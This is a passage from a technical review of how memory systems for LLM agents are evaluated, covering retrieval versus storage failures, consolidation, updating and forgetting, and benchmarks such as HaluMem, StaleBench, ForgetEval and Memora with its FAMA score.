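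The most serious objection is that, in practice, systems might fail mainly at retrieval. If the other three factors in the equation were all close to 1, a retrieval score would be a good substitute for the whole. *EvalMem* supports this objection. It checked seven memory systems on LoCoMo and assigned each wrong answer to one or more causes. Retrieval was at fault in 22.1 per cent of all questions, storage in 7.7 per cent and answering in 6.5 per cent, and the order was the same on LongMemEval-S. *Where Did the Evidence Go?* (2026) found that, before the model answers, the search often misses part of the evidence and the system sometimes discards relevant turns it has already found.

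Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, varied writing and retrieval independently. They combined three ways of storing LoCoMo's conversations with three ways of searching them, and had GPT-5-mini answer 1,540 questions from the top five results. The keyword search was BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. The third method pooled the results of the other two and had GPT-5.2 choose the best five. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

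| | Embedding search | Keyword search | Both, then reranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim pieces | 77.9 | 59.2 | 81.1 |
| Extracted facts | 72.2 | 49.4 | 77.3 |
| Session summaries | 70.1 | 62.7 | 73.3 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the dominant factor because average accuracy varies by 20 points across search methods. They put the effect of writing at 3 to 8 points, but their results show gaps between the best and worst ways of writing of 7.8 points with embedding search, 13.3 with keyword search and 7.8 with the combined method. Most of the 20-point range comes from including keyword search on its own. The other two search methods differ by an average of 3.8 points, less than any of the gaps between ways of writing.

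Their count of failures also overstates the role of retrieval. They classify a wrong answer as a retrieval failure if the system did not retrieve enough information, even if the store never contained the detail. Some of these retrieval failures, which range from 11 to 46 per cent of questions, are therefore failures to store the detail.

An reached the opposite ranking. Changing what the system stored moved accuracy by 16 to 22 points, while adding a reranker to a plain search moved it by 2.9 points on LoCoMo and 0.6 on LongMemEval-S. The two studies are compatible because a stage's apparent importance depends on how bad the worst option tested is. One study included a weak search method, and the other included a form of extraction that lost a lot of detail. In both studies, verbatim storage usually did best.

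Comparisons mislead more easily when methods differ in both what they store and how they search it. An earlier version of Huang's test compared methods that searched the whole history with methods that searched only a small store. Reproducing that comparison gave the better search method an apparent advantage of 68.7 points. When both methods searched the same small store, the advantage was 15.5 points. The rest of the original advantage came from access to facts that the other method had discarded.

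*EvalMem* avoids the problem in Yuan and colleagues' failure count because it checks whether the missing fact is in the store before attributing a failure to retrieval. Its result is the best evidence that retrieval is the most common point of failure on current question-answering tests. But those tests demand little of storage and utilisation. In Huang's experiment, a tight storage limit made discarded facts the only cause of failure, so the bottleneck in one setting does not reliably predict the bottleneck in another.

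### Insufficient or uninformative

The argument supports the weak conclusion that a retrieval score is not sufficient to show that memory works. One good counterexample is enough to establish this, and the two models in DyadMem provide it. The argument does not support the stronger conclusion that retrieval scores are uninformative, meaning that a better score gives no reason to expect better results for a user. The evidence is mostly against that conclusion, although critics of retrieval tests sometimes write as though they had shown it.

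Several studies have compared retrieval scores with later success, usually by calculating a correlation coefficient, *r*, which is 1 when two quantities rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. Across their nine combinations, Yuan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between accuracy and precision, the share of retrieved entries that were relevant. That figure probably overstates the relationship, because it rests on only nine points and the LLM judge that decided which entries were relevant was given the correct answer. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) also reports that memory systems with higher recall on LoCoMo tended to produce better answers, but that two models using the same memory system, HippoRAG, had similar final scores despite a small difference in recall.

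Recall and full-pipeline accuracy are more weakly correlated in DyadMem. The correlation across its 20 models is about 0.54, so differences in recall account for roughly 30 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough*, examined tasks instead of answers. They used 40 shopping tasks from MemoryArena, each with six purchases that could depend on earlier ones, and ran them with three memory systems, three LLMs and three repetitions. Runs without memory served as the baseline. Nothing from an earlier purchase reached the model except through the memory system. They measured progress as the share of the six steps completed:

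| | Records retrieved per run | Share of retrieved records used | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | – | 0.238 |
| Mem0 | 11.4 | 84% | 0.316 |
| Hindsight | 14.5 | 71% | 0.311 |
| Acontext | 14.7 | 15% | 0.261 |

Acontext retrieved the most records but helped the least. Within tasks, the number of records retrieved correlated with progress at 0.24 for Mem0 and 0.16 for Acontext. This count is a much cruder measure than recall because it ignores relevance, and the estimates of use relied partly on word overlap and an LLM's judgement. Results also depended heavily on the model. Mem0 raised GPT-5.5's progress from 0.178 to 0.343 but left Gemini 3.5 Flash's unchanged at about 0.23.

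The product form explains why these correlations differ so much. Yuan and colleagues used one model and asked for stated facts, so utilisation hardly varied. When the other factors are constant, success is proportional to retrieval. In DyadMem, every model wrote, updated and used its own memories, so all the factors varied together. A developer choosing between search methods for one system and one model can reasonably rely on a retrieval score, but the score is much weaker evidence for choosing between complete assistants.

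Even within one system, higher recall does not always lead to more correct answers. When *EvalMem* raised the number of retrieved entries from 10 to 20, the systems found more evidence but answered slightly fewer questions correctly, because the extra entries were mostly distractions. In An's study, linking the extracted facts in a graph raised recall on LoCoMo from 25.8 to 71.8 per cent, but the linked version answered only 28.0 per cent of the questions correctly.

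Systems can also rank differently on different tests. *MemDerive* reports that Mem0 scored 84.0 per cent on LongMemEval and plain BM25 search scored 78.6 per cent. But on questions whose answers are not stated in any single record, BM25 scored 58.3 per cent and none of the four memory systems, including Mem0, scored above 48.3 per cent.

*MELT* (Lin, 2026) reports a larger reversal between two systems. ShisaD passed 95.4 per cent of 217 lifecycle tests, which cover correcting, maintaining and recalling memories, and Memobase passed 44.6 per cent. On LoCoMo, a conventional question-answering benchmark, Memobase scored 42.0 per cent and ShisaD 6.2 per cent. These are single preliminary runs, and Lin's team develops ShisaD, whose design suits the lifecycle tests. The reversal supports the weak conclusion, but it is equally strong evidence against the strong one, because a team that had run only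 the lifecycle tests would have missed that ShisaD did very poorly on questions about long conversations.

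## Writing and consolidating memories

Retrieval-only tests barely test how well a memory system writes memories. But an agent can recall only what the system has stored, and the system has to store it before anyone knows what the user will ask.

### What to keep and how to word it

Most memory systems divide a conversation into windows of one turn, session or topic before an LLM extracts facts, according to *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026). The developer also has to decide what counts as a key fact, how to word it, how much context to include and what to record about its source.

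A rule for updating memory that suits one user may not suit another. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Memory Rubrics*, point out that overwriting an old preference helps someone whose tastes change often but can harm someone whose tastes are stable. If a user with stable tastes complains about one hot curry, the system should not delete a long-standing liking for spicy food. The right rule also depends on the task. In an example from *FlexA-Mem* (2026), an agent that has to send money may need the details of an earlier login, but nothing in the payment request would prompt a search for them.

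Small changes in wording can alter what a memory means. In An's example, a user tells a programming assistant, "Please use type hints everywhere." A summary saying that the user prefers type hints omits "everywhere", so the assistant may leave some hints out. In An's test of such instructions, an agent with summarised memory gave the exact answer 14 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for one that retrieved the original wording. Exact matching exaggerates the gap, since a correct paraphrase gets no credit.

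An entry also has to make sense on its own. "He can't eat nuts" is useless if nobody can tell who "he" is. *LycheeMemory V2* replaces pronouns with names, and phrases such as "last Saturday" with dates, while the surrounding conversation is still available. Each entry also includes names, dates and a link to the original dialogue. How well this works depends on how much of the conversation is processed at once. In *RecMem*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2026) warn that large fixed blocks mix unrelated topics, whereas single messages can lose their meaning because a reply often depends on the question before it. Their system stores each user message together with its reply.

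A link to the source lets someone check an entry that looks plausible but is wrong. *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (Sharma and Lall, 2026) traces one question for which an extraction system picked out the right fact but stored it under the wrong speaker's name.

### Extraction and consolidation

Extraction records a fact that someone stated. Consolidation forms something that no single session states, such as a monthly total or a settled preference.

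Suppose the invented user sets herself a limit of £200 a month for restaurants. In June she mentions bills of £42, £35 and £58 in three separate sessions. Extraction produces an entry for each bill, and consolidation adds them up to £135, a total she never stated. If she also turned down a late booking in each session, consolidation could produce a note that she prefers to eat early.

An agent could keep only the transcripts, or it could also keep the running total. Either way, it can answer £35 if she asks how much the second bill was, so that question does not distinguish the two memories. If she asks whether she can afford a £70 dinner on 28 June, the agent with the total can see that she has £65 left and say no. The agent with only the transcripts can reach the same answer, but it has to retrieve the limit and all three bills. If its search misses the £58 bill, it will calculate that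 she has £123 left and say yes.

A single-fact question can even score a less useful memory above a more useful one. An agent that kept the total and discarded the bills would fail the question about the second bill but give the right advice about dinner. Memora's reasoning questions do test consolidation, for example by asking for the budget remaining after a series of logged expenses, according to Genies' *When Memory Spans Months*.

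### Scoring each step separately

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) scores the steps of memory separately. In one example, a simulated user named Barbara has just become a Senior Researcher. If the agent calls her a Lead Research Scientist, the system may have failed to record the promotion or to replace her old title, or the model may have invented the title it gave.

The benchmark simulates 20 users whose jobs, health, relationships and tastes change over 10 to 20 years. LLMs generated each user's life events, then the facts a memory system should store, then conversations that reveal those facts. The benchmark has 14,948 facts and 3,467 questions. The Medium version has about 160,000 tokens of conversation per user. The Long version keeps the same facts and questions but adds unrelated factual and mathematical exchanges until each history reaches about a million tokens. Eight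 annotators checked 700 sessions from the Medium version and judged 95.7 per cent of the material correct.

Most benchmarks ask their questions after the final session, but Chen and colleagues test the system after each session that contains something to score. GPT-4o judges three tasks:

- **Extraction.** Recall is the share of the listed facts that the system stored, and accuracy is the share of its entries that are correct, with half marks for partly correct ones. The assistant in the conversations also makes some false statements about the user, which the user never confirms. The system should not store these.
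- **Updating.** For each fact that changed, the judge examines the ten most relevant entries and marks the update as correct, wrong or missing.
- **Answering.** GPT-4o answers each question from 20 retrieved entries, and the judge marks the answer as correct, wrong or missing.

The table gives the main results as percentages. Zep has no extraction scores because its interface does not list everything it stored from a session.

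| | Extraction recall | Extraction accuracy | Correct updates | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medium** | | | | |
| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 62.1 | 67.2 |
| Zep | – | – | 47.3 | 55.5 |
| Mem0 with graph | 43.3 | 61.9 | 24.5 | 54.7 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 16.4 | 54.1 |
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 25.5 | 53.0 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 32.3 | 5.2 | 35.3 |
| **Long** | | | | |
| MemOS | 81.9 | 43.8 | 65.3 | 64.4 |
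| Supermemory | 53.0 | 29.7 | 17.0 | 53.8 |
| Zep | – | – | 37.4 | 50.2 |
| Memobase | 6.2 | 25.6 | 4.1 | 33.6 |
| Mem0 with graph | 2.2 | 41.3 | 1.5 | 32.4 |
| Mem0 | 3.2 | 46.0 | 1.5 | 28.1 |

On the Medium version, every system with extraction scores except MemOS stored less than half of the facts. The systems did better on important facts. When Chen and colleagues weighted the facts by importance, Mem0's recall rose from 42.9 to 65.0 per cent, although part of that rise came from giving half marks for partly recorded facts.

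A system that fails to extract a fact also has no entry to correct when that fact later changes. Mem0 missed 74.0 per cent of the updates on the Medium version and got only 0.5 per cent wrong. All the systems had a wrong-update rate below 2 per cent, but Chen and colleagues caution that this is weak evidence of reliability, because few facts reached the updating step.

Mem0's results show most clearly how missing memories lead to wrong answers. After the unrelated exchanges were added, it stored 2,433 entries instead of 16,291, and its answer accuracy fell from 53.0 to 28.1 per cent. Harder search probably doesn't explain the drop, because there were far fewer entries to search. Across systems, the quality of stored memories is less closely related to answer accuracy. Zep made almost three times as many correct updates as Supermemory on the Medium version, but its answer accuracy was only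 1.4 percentage points higher. Only 180 of the 3,467 questions test changed facts, so poor updating has little effect on the overall score.

The answer score can also hide the fact that an agent stored almost nothing. On the Long version, Mem0 stored 3.2 per cent of the facts and still answered 28.1 per cent of the questions correctly. Nearly a quarter of the questions concern details that the user never mentioned. The correct response is to say so, which an agent that remembers nothing could do.

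MemOS led partly because it stored so much. It wrote 71,793 entries on the Medium version, nearly five times the number of listed facts, and ignored only 44.9 per cent of the assistant's false statements. Memobase, which stored far less, ignored 80.8 per cent. MemOS's developer, MemTensor, employs several of the benchmark's authors, so it would be useful for an independent group to replicate the result.

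### Checking one memory at one moment

*Personalize-then-Store* (In et al.) tests memory systems that have limited space, using simulated users who differ in which topics form long projects. One user might develop a menu over several months and occasionally ask about travel, while another plans a honeymoon and occasionally wants a recipe. In the study's basic version, each user has 54 sessions on average and about 53 facts worth keeping.

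Each fact has a required lifetime. The system should hold a lasting preference until the user changes it, and a decision about a project at least until the project ends. If *n*ᵣ is the number of sessions for which the system should hold fact *r*, and *h*ᵣ the number for which it does, then

Retention rate = Σ*h*ᵣ / Σ*n*ᵣ.

For example, suppose a system must keep one fact for 10 sessions and another for 30. If it keeps the first for only 4 sessions and the second for all 30, its retention rate is 34/40, or 85 per cent, which gives more weight to the fact that had to be kept longer.

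To limit the cost, In and colleagues sample 20 moments in each fact's lifetime. At each moment, an LLM judge looks for the fact among the ten stored entries most similar to it. When a person checked 100 cases, they agreed with 95 per cent of the judge's findings that a fact was present, and the judge detected 89 per cent of the facts that the person found.

In a single test, the agent receives a question that depends on a particular fact, retrieves five entries from its memory store and answers from those alone. The evaluator checks whether the fact was in the store at that moment, whether it was among the five entries and whether the answer was correct. Retrieval failed if the store holds the fact but the five entries don't, and utilisation failed if the entries include the fact but the answer is still wrong. Separate tests would make this diagnosis less reliable, because the store might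 change between them.

When Mem0 wrote memories from every session, its retention rate was 52.6 per cent. When the researchers specified which one-off sessions to skip, the rate rose to 62.2 per cent. The rate for Memory-R1, which also writes with an LLM, rose from 55.9 to 60.3 per cent. Even with perfect identification of the sessions to skip, Mem0 lacked the needed fact more than a third of the time. Skipping sessions helped most when the store could hold only 100 or 200 entries, and less at 500.

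LLMs could not reliably give the same advice. When Qwen3-14B judged each session by itself, it skipped 45.7 per cent of the sessions worth storing. When it kept notes on the user's projects, it skipped only 11.5 per cent, but it also stored 28.0 per cent of the one-off sessions. Keeping notes barely improved on writing from every session, and simpler methods did worse than that. It also failed when a project ended and the user's interest in the topic became occasional, because the model kept assigning new sessions to the old project.

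The benchmark's design favours skipping one-off sessions, because they contain no facts that the test counts. In real conversations, one-off sessions can include facts worth remembering. The nut allergy in the invented example came up during a one-off request about trains, and a system that skipped that session would have lost it.

### Tests that change only the stored text

In An's main comparison, verbatim text beat extracted facts by 16 and 22 points, but the comparison did not show why. Further tests suggest that missing detail was mostly responsible. Randomly deleting four-fifths of the text from the verbatim pieces lowered accuracy on LoCoMo from 43.9 to 9.0 per cent. Storing the extracted facts alongside the full text gave 42.5 per cent, not significantly different from the text alone, so the harm came from replacing the text.

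Extraction outperformed verbatim storage when An wrote conversations whose facts matched the categories the extractor looked for. On questions that combined two or three of these facts, the same system passed 81.0 per cent with extraction and about 25 per cent with verbatim storage. A simpler search over verbatim text passed 55.5 per cent, so the search method accounted for much of the difference.

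Repeated consolidation can do more damage than a single pass. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* studied lessons that agents draw from solving problems. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 puzzles in one set without memory. It then received the correct solutions and revised its written lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only 52.6 per cent of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from the whole set at once, it still solved them all.

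A further experiment presented the same puzzles in the same order and changed only how the model could update its memory:

| Update rule | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Add entries while seeing earlier ones | 50.0% |
| Add or delete entries, without rewriting | 64.0% |
| Add entries without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw attempts | 76.6% |

Rewriting memories caused some of the decline, and earlier mistakes influenced later entries. But even the best consolidation method lost something the first time it condensed an attempt. More capable models also declined. With full control over its own memory, GPT-5.5 improved from 78 to 80 per cent and then fell to 68. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58 per cent and then fell to 48, so its memory still helped overall.

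One of the failures was that the models often dropped the conditions under which a puzzle lesson applied. Facts about a user differ from puzzle lessons, but the same failure could easily affect them. For example, a merged note about an allergy can omit who has it.

Consolidation does better against cruder alternatives. In *Use and Disuse* (2026), an agent that condensed older material scored 78.7 per cent on ToolBench, a test of using software tools, compared with 65.7 per cent when it cut the material off. When consolidation ignored the purpose of the current work, the share of filler it kept rose from 14 to 63 per cent, and scores fell by 23.1 points when tasks were interleaved and by 7.3 when each ran alone.

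Keeping every session separate can fail badly when memories are stored in the model's weights. *RPMem* (2026) turned each session into a small adjustment to the weights and compared ways of combining these adjustments on PERMA, a personalisation benchmark. Keeping only the latest session's adjustment gave 53.6 per cent accuracy. One way of averaging all the adjustments raised accuracy by 0.65 points, and another lowered it by 8 points. Joining all the adjustments without merging them gave 13.8 per cent.

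For text memories, whether extracted facts or raw records work better seems to depend on how much the model can receive at once. Sharma and Lall preregistered a test comparing their own extraction system with raw turns chosen by a small decision model. With room for only three extracted facts, or a similar length of raw text, the raw turns were at most 3.0 points less accurate on 778 LoCoMo questions, within the 5-point margin they had set. With more room, extraction systems were more accurate, though they attribute part of that advantage to limits in how they selected the raw turns. They also describe a study by Kang and colleagues in which consolidation raised accuracy by up to 48 points when the model could receive only 32 tokens of memory, roughly two sentences. In that study, raw records were preferable once they fitted within the token limit.

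Sharma and Lall's extractor may have lost less than An's because it processed every message separately, while An's read 40 turns at a time. An found no significant gain from processing one session at a time but did not test single messages. Most of these comparisons use question-answering benchmarks, which favour raw text. An notes that personalisation remains untested.

### Whether to store everything

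If raw text works so well, an agent could keep all of it without deciding what to save. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) presents a system that summarises its current context when space runs out but also saves the complete history. The agent can recover details the summary left out by searching that history with grep, a tool that finds text matching a pattern. *FlexA-Mem* also keeps all the raw text and decides at each request how much of each record to show the model.

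Writing costs much less with this approach. In Sharma and Lall's test, storing raw turns cost 3,061 times less than extracting facts. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Mem0 took about 46 hours to write the Medium conversations and 42 minutes to retrieve from them. But raw text costs more to read. An's verbatim system cost 65 per cent more per question than extraction, although the cost per thousand correct answers was similar, at $12.50 for verbatim storage and $11.90 for extraction.

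Developers can also consolidate less often. *LycheeMemory V2* processes a whole segment of conversation at once, so it used 86.0 per cent fewer tokens for writing on LoCoMo than A-Mem, which processes every exchange. Dai and colleagues store every exchange but call an LLM only when enough similar ones have accumulated, which saved up to 87 per cent. An allergy mentioned once would probably remain in their raw store and never enter a consolidated note.

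Noise is a stronger objection. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes current systems as swinging between keeping too much and forgetting too much. An's verbatim system declined to answer 6.5 per cent of LoCoMo's unanswerable questions, while the extraction system declined 15.0 per cent. The raw text more often contained a related fact, which the model then presented as the answer. A complete history also helps only if the agent searches it, whereas a short profile that is always in the prompt could include the partner's allergy.

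The evidence therefore supports keeping both the original text and consolidated notes that link back to it. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* concludes that raw histories alone cannot be a permanent solution because they grow without limit and are hard to apply to new problems.

Privacy is a reason to keep less, even when storage is cheap. A complete history includes remarks that no later task will need, and information about people who never agreed to have it stored, such as the user's partner. In and colleagues warn that long records covering many parts of someone's life could enable surveillance, profiling and manipulation. They recommend asking for consent before storing personal information and letting users inspect, correct and delete it. Consolidation does not remove the risk, because it can produce sensitive conclusions that the user never stated. A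 user who deletes a conversation may expect any conclusions drawn from it to disappear too, but the system can find them only if it recorded which conversation they came from.

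## Updating and forgetting

A memory can be correct when the system stores it and wrong by the time the agent uses it. The user may have changed her diet, corrected a mistake, finished a task or asked the assistant to forget something. Many memory systems find stored items by similarity search, which gives an old value and its replacement almost the same score.

### Why similarity search has trouble with change

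Suppose a programming assistant has stored "the service runs on port 8000" and, after a migration, "the service runs on port 8080". A question about the port mentions the service but neither number, so both statements get about the same similarity score, which doesn't show which one is still true.

Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, uses this example and also tests whether similarity could reveal the change earlier, when the second statement arrives. Statements that contradicted an earlier one had an average cosine similarity of 0.812 to it, compared with 0.800 for statements that repeated it. Contradictions can score as high as repetitions because changing one number leaves a sentence almost intact, whereas a paraphrase can change most of its words. The test had only 22 contradictions and 32 repetitions, so the slightly higher average for contradictions means little,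 but the scores overlapped so much that no threshold separated the two groups well. Yadav sells a memory product that instead replaces old values by a fixed rule.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measures how often this problem produces an outdated result. It uses 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rode for, and reports results on 468 of them. The store held every version of each fact, and each question asked for the current one. Embedding search ranked an outdated version first for 53.0 per cent of questions, and keyword search did so for 59.2 per cent.

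A simple repair is to take the two most similar results and put the newer one first. This raised the share of questions with the current version on top from 46.4 to 92.5 per cent, but the outdated version was still among the five results given to the model. Without dates in the prompt, the share of questions Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly fell from 55.8 to 32.9 per cent after the repair, while GLM-4.6's share rose from 61.1 to 67.7 per cent.

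Murshed then compared a system that had removed outdated versions from its store with one that had kept them. Both returned the same first result for all 468 questions. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3 per cent correctly when the old versions were removed and 32.7 per cent when they were kept. For GLM-4.6, the figures were 97.9 and 68.4 per cent. The system that kept everything had the current version among its first five results slightly more often, so that measure did not predict which system would lead to more correct answers. When the prompt gave a year for each statement, Qwen2.5-14B scored 98.3 per cent with both systems, and the gap for GLM-4.6 shrank to 1.5 points. Reliable dates can therefore be about as effective as deleting old versions.

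To remove an old version, a system must also recognise that two statements are about the same fact. Murshed's statements came from templates that normally gave each person's full name. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", a system that merged statements above a similarity threshold ranked the current version first for 51.3 per cent of questions, down from 85.9 per cent with full names.

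A system may detect that a fact has changed but still retrieve the old version. In a smaller test on 150 facts, Graphiti, which has the same design as Zep, marked the old version as invalid in 157 of 179 cases, but its default search ignored these marks. The search ranked the current version first for 34.7 per cent of questions, and for 83.3 per cent when Murshed made it use the marks. A system can also remove too much. ERASE, a published method that Murshed reimplemented, uses an LLM to review the five nearest stored facts whenever a new one arrives. When the LLM was Qwen2.5-14B, it sometimes deleted facts about people the new statement did not mention.

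### Four kinds of change

Tests of updating often treat every change as a new value replacing an old one. For a user, at least four kinds of change matter, and the right response differs:

| Kind of change | Example | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | She said her partner was allergic to all nuts, then explains that it is only peanuts | Use the new value for the past as well as the present, because the old one was never true |
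| Change over time | She ate fish in January and became vegetarian in March | Use the new value now, and keep the old one for questions about the past |
| Deletion on request | She asks the assistant to forget her partner's allergy | Erase the item and anything derived from it, and leave other memories intact |
| Expiry | She has a train ticket for 12 May | Stop treating the journey as upcoming after that date, without a reminder from her |

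A system that overwrites old values loses the distinction between a correction and a change over time. If she asks in June what she used to eat, "fish" is the right answer, but the old allergy entry was never true. Databases handle this by recording both when a fact was true and when someone entered it, a method that Yadav adapts for agents. The system gives the old value an end date if the fact changed, and withdraws it entirely if it was a mistake.

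The old value can also help the agent interpret the new one. *TRANSMEM* (2026) gives the example of a user who preferred short solo workouts until joining a hiking group. When this user asks for weekend ideas, the most useful memory may be the change itself, even though the request doesn't resemble it. The system stores each change as a separate record containing the old preference, the new one, the reason and the date it took effect. On PersonaMem, a multiple-choice test of changing preferences, it scored 1.8 to 4.8 points higher overall than the best competing memory system. The benefit was less clear for questions about the user's latest preferences, where the system came first in only two of the four comparisons.

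Deletion on request is harder because the agent has to remove everything the request covers and nothing else. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (Yang, 2026) presents ForgetEval, a benchmark that separately tests replacement, chains of replacements, expiry, forgetting everything about one person, and erasing a specific record. After each change, the first ten search results must contain every fact that should survive and none that should not. For example, a system asked to erase the address alice@x must keep alice.smith@x.

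On ForgetEval's 385 hardest cases, three systems that applied changes by fixed rules passed between 63 and 68 per cent. Adding an LLM to interpret each change raised two systems, one of them Yang's own, to 92 and 93 per cent. MemPalace, which keeps everything verbatim and has no delete function, passed none of the 385, although it passed 60 of 150 questions on Memora, the benchmark by Uddin and colleagues. These tests examine only search results, so a pass does not prove that the system has erased the underlying data.

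Some systems cannot fully carry out a deletion request. According to *HEAMS* (2026), a framework for testing memory systems, Letta's agent can edit its core memory when a user asks it to forget something, but it cannot delete archived passages or the conversation history. HippoRAG 2 deletes a passage only when it receives the passage's exact text.

When a memory expires, the system receives no new statement that would prompt an update. Yang gives the example of a one-time verification code that stays in memory alongside lasting preferences. Age alone is a poor guide to which memories have expired, since a code may be useless after ten minutes and an allergy may last for life. When the system stores a memory, it therefore has to work out how long that memory will stay valid.

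### How Memora tests changing memories

Memora tests whether an agent can follow months of such changes and then answer from the current state. Uddin and colleagues built it around ten simulated professionals, such as a software engineer. Each has preferences (such as films and music), activities (such as expenses and to-do items) and goals (such as a food budget). A simulator decides when each item appears, changes or disappears, and records the full state of the user's memory before and after every session. LLMs then write the conversations. Three other LLMs check each conversation against the record, and all three must accept it. People also check a 5 per cent sample.

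The histories come in three lengths:

| | Weekly | Monthly | Quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per persona, average | 155 | 615 | 1,991 |
| Updates and deletions before a question, average | 2.7 | 8.8 | 14.8 |
| Questions | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Criteria per question, average | 5.0 | 9.5 | 16.3 |

These are very heavy users, with about 22 sessions a day, though many of the sessions contain nothing to remember.

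The questions fall into three tasks. *Remembering* requires the agent to recall stored information in its current form. In one example, a researcher adds three items to her to-do list over several sessions: planning to attend a conference, visiting the library and preparing lecture materials. She later says she has done the first two. When she asks for the list, the agent should name only the lecture materials.

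*Reasoning* requires the agent to combine information from several sessions. One user sets a goal of 7,500 steps a day and mentions step counts in seven sessions. The agent has to report the average, 10,321, and say that the user met the goal.

*Recommending* requires a suggestion that fits the user's current tastes. One user likes the director Nicholas Ray and the actor James Stewart, then loses interest in Ray and comes to prefer Joan Crawford to Stewart. A film recommendation should reflect the new preference for Crawford, not either of the older ones.

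In these examples, Memora's deletions are closer to changes over time. The researcher has finished a task and the film fan has outgrown a director, but neither wants the assistant to erase the history. Memora therefore tests whether an agent uses outdated information in its reply, not whether a system can honour a request for privacy.

### The Memora score

Each question has two lists of yes-or-no criteria. Presence criteria name current facts the reply should include, and absence criteria name outdated facts it should omit. Three LLM judges (GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) assess each criterion separately, and the majority decides.

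Uddin and colleagues compared 100 of these decisions with the judgements of three people and found average agreement of 88.3 per cent. The LLM judges had split two to one on half of the sample, where agreement was 82.7 per cent, and had been unanimous on the rest, where it was 94 per cent. Most decisions in the benchmark were unanimous, so overall agreement is probably somewhat higher than 88.3 per cent.

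The judges' decisions then produce a score called Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy, or FAMA:

FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ(1 − FAA)).

MPA, memory presence accuracy, is the share of presence criteria that the reply meets. FAA, forgetting absence accuracy, is the share of absence criteria that it meets, so 1 − FAA is the share of the listed outdated facts that it wrongly uses. The weight λ is the share of all the question's criteria that are absence criteria. If *P* is the number of presence criteria and *F* the number of absence criteria, then

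λ = *F* / (*P* + *F*).

The formula becomes easier to interpret when written in terms of counts. Suppose the reply includes *p* of the *P* current facts and *f* of the *F* outdated ones. Then MPA = *p*/*P* and 1 − FAA = *f*/*F*. When λ multiplies *f*/*F*, the *F* cancels, which leaves

FAMA = max(0, *p*/*P* − *f*/(*P* + *F*)).

Each current fact therefore adds 1/*P* to the score, and each outdated fact subtracts 1/(*P* + *F*).

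For example, a question might have three current facts to include and two outdated facts to omit. If the reply includes all three current facts and one outdated fact, MPA is 1, FAA is 1/2 and λ is 2/5, or 0.4. The score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, whereas a test that checked only for the current facts would give 1.0.

Because *P* + *F* is larger than *P*, an outdated fact always lowers the score by less than a current fact raises it. With one criterion of each kind, a reply that gives both the old and the new value scores 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the question is what the invented user eats, an agent could say that she is vegetarian and eats fish and still get half marks, though that reply would be little help in planning dinner. Partial credit makes more sense for a to-do list, where one finished task among several current ones is only a nuisance.

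The lower limit of zero also hides the difference between an agent that gives only the old value and one that admits it doesn't know. Both receive zero, although the first would score −0.5 without the limit. The second is safer, because the user can see that it needs to be told the current value.

A strict judge can also penalise a helpful explanation. In the published film example, the model reply recommends *Mildred Pierce*, which stars Crawford, and notes that the user has been leaning away from Stewart. For one criterion, judges check whether the reply reflects or mentions the user's preference for Stewart. If they answered yes, the score would fall from 1 to 0.67, even though the reply describes the change correctly.

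### Results on Memora

Uddin and colleagues tested four LLMs without a memory system (Qwen3-32B, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and six memory agents (A-Mem, LangMem, Mem0, Memobase, MemoryOS and Nemori). The table gives FAMA on a scale of 0 to 100. The LLMs ran without extended reasoning.

| Task and duration | LLMs, average | Memory agents, average | Best memory agent |
|---|---|---|---|
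| **Remembering** | | | |
| Weekly | 24.8 | 57.3 | A-Mem, 71.8 |
| Monthly | 20.5 | 33.2 | Nemori, 44.1 |
| Quarterly | 20.3 | 29.0 | A-Mem, 40.8 |
| **Recommending** | | | |
| Weekly | 48.4 | 53.5 | Memobase, 68.9 |
| Monthly | 46.6 | 45.1 | Memobase, 58.5 |
| Quarterly | 49.7 | 39.8 | Memobase, 45.6 |
| **Reasoning** | | | |
| Weekly | 6.0 | 17.6 | LangMem, 30.0 |
| Monthly | 2.3 | 4.8 | LangMem, 14.0 |
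| Quarterly | 4.1 | 5.2 | LangMem, 11.0 |

The memory agents were much better than the LLMs at remembering, although their advantage shrank as the histories grew. The LLMs overtook them on recommendations in the longer histories. Uddin and colleagues attribute this to the task being loose, since a model can infer someone's tastes from whatever conversations it still has access to. A-Mem had the highest weekly and quarterly scores on remembering but the lowest weekly score on reasoning, so a system's score on one task is a poor guide to its score on another. Extended reasoning slightly raised the LLMs' recommending scores and barely changed their remembering scores.

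The penalty for outdated facts is the presence score minus FAMA. Summed across the three tasks, for a maximum of 300 points, it averaged 18.2 for the six memory agents on weekly histories and 29.5 on quarterly ones, and it rose for every agent. Their presence scores fell from weekly to quarterly histories, so the share of the presence score lost to the penalty rose from 12 to 29 per cent.

Uddin and colleagues conclude that agents rely more on obsolete information as their memories accumulate. That is the most natural reading of the results, but the questions also changed. If absence criteria made up a larger share of the criteria on the quarterly questions, λ would be higher and the same reliance on obsolete information would be penalised more heavily.

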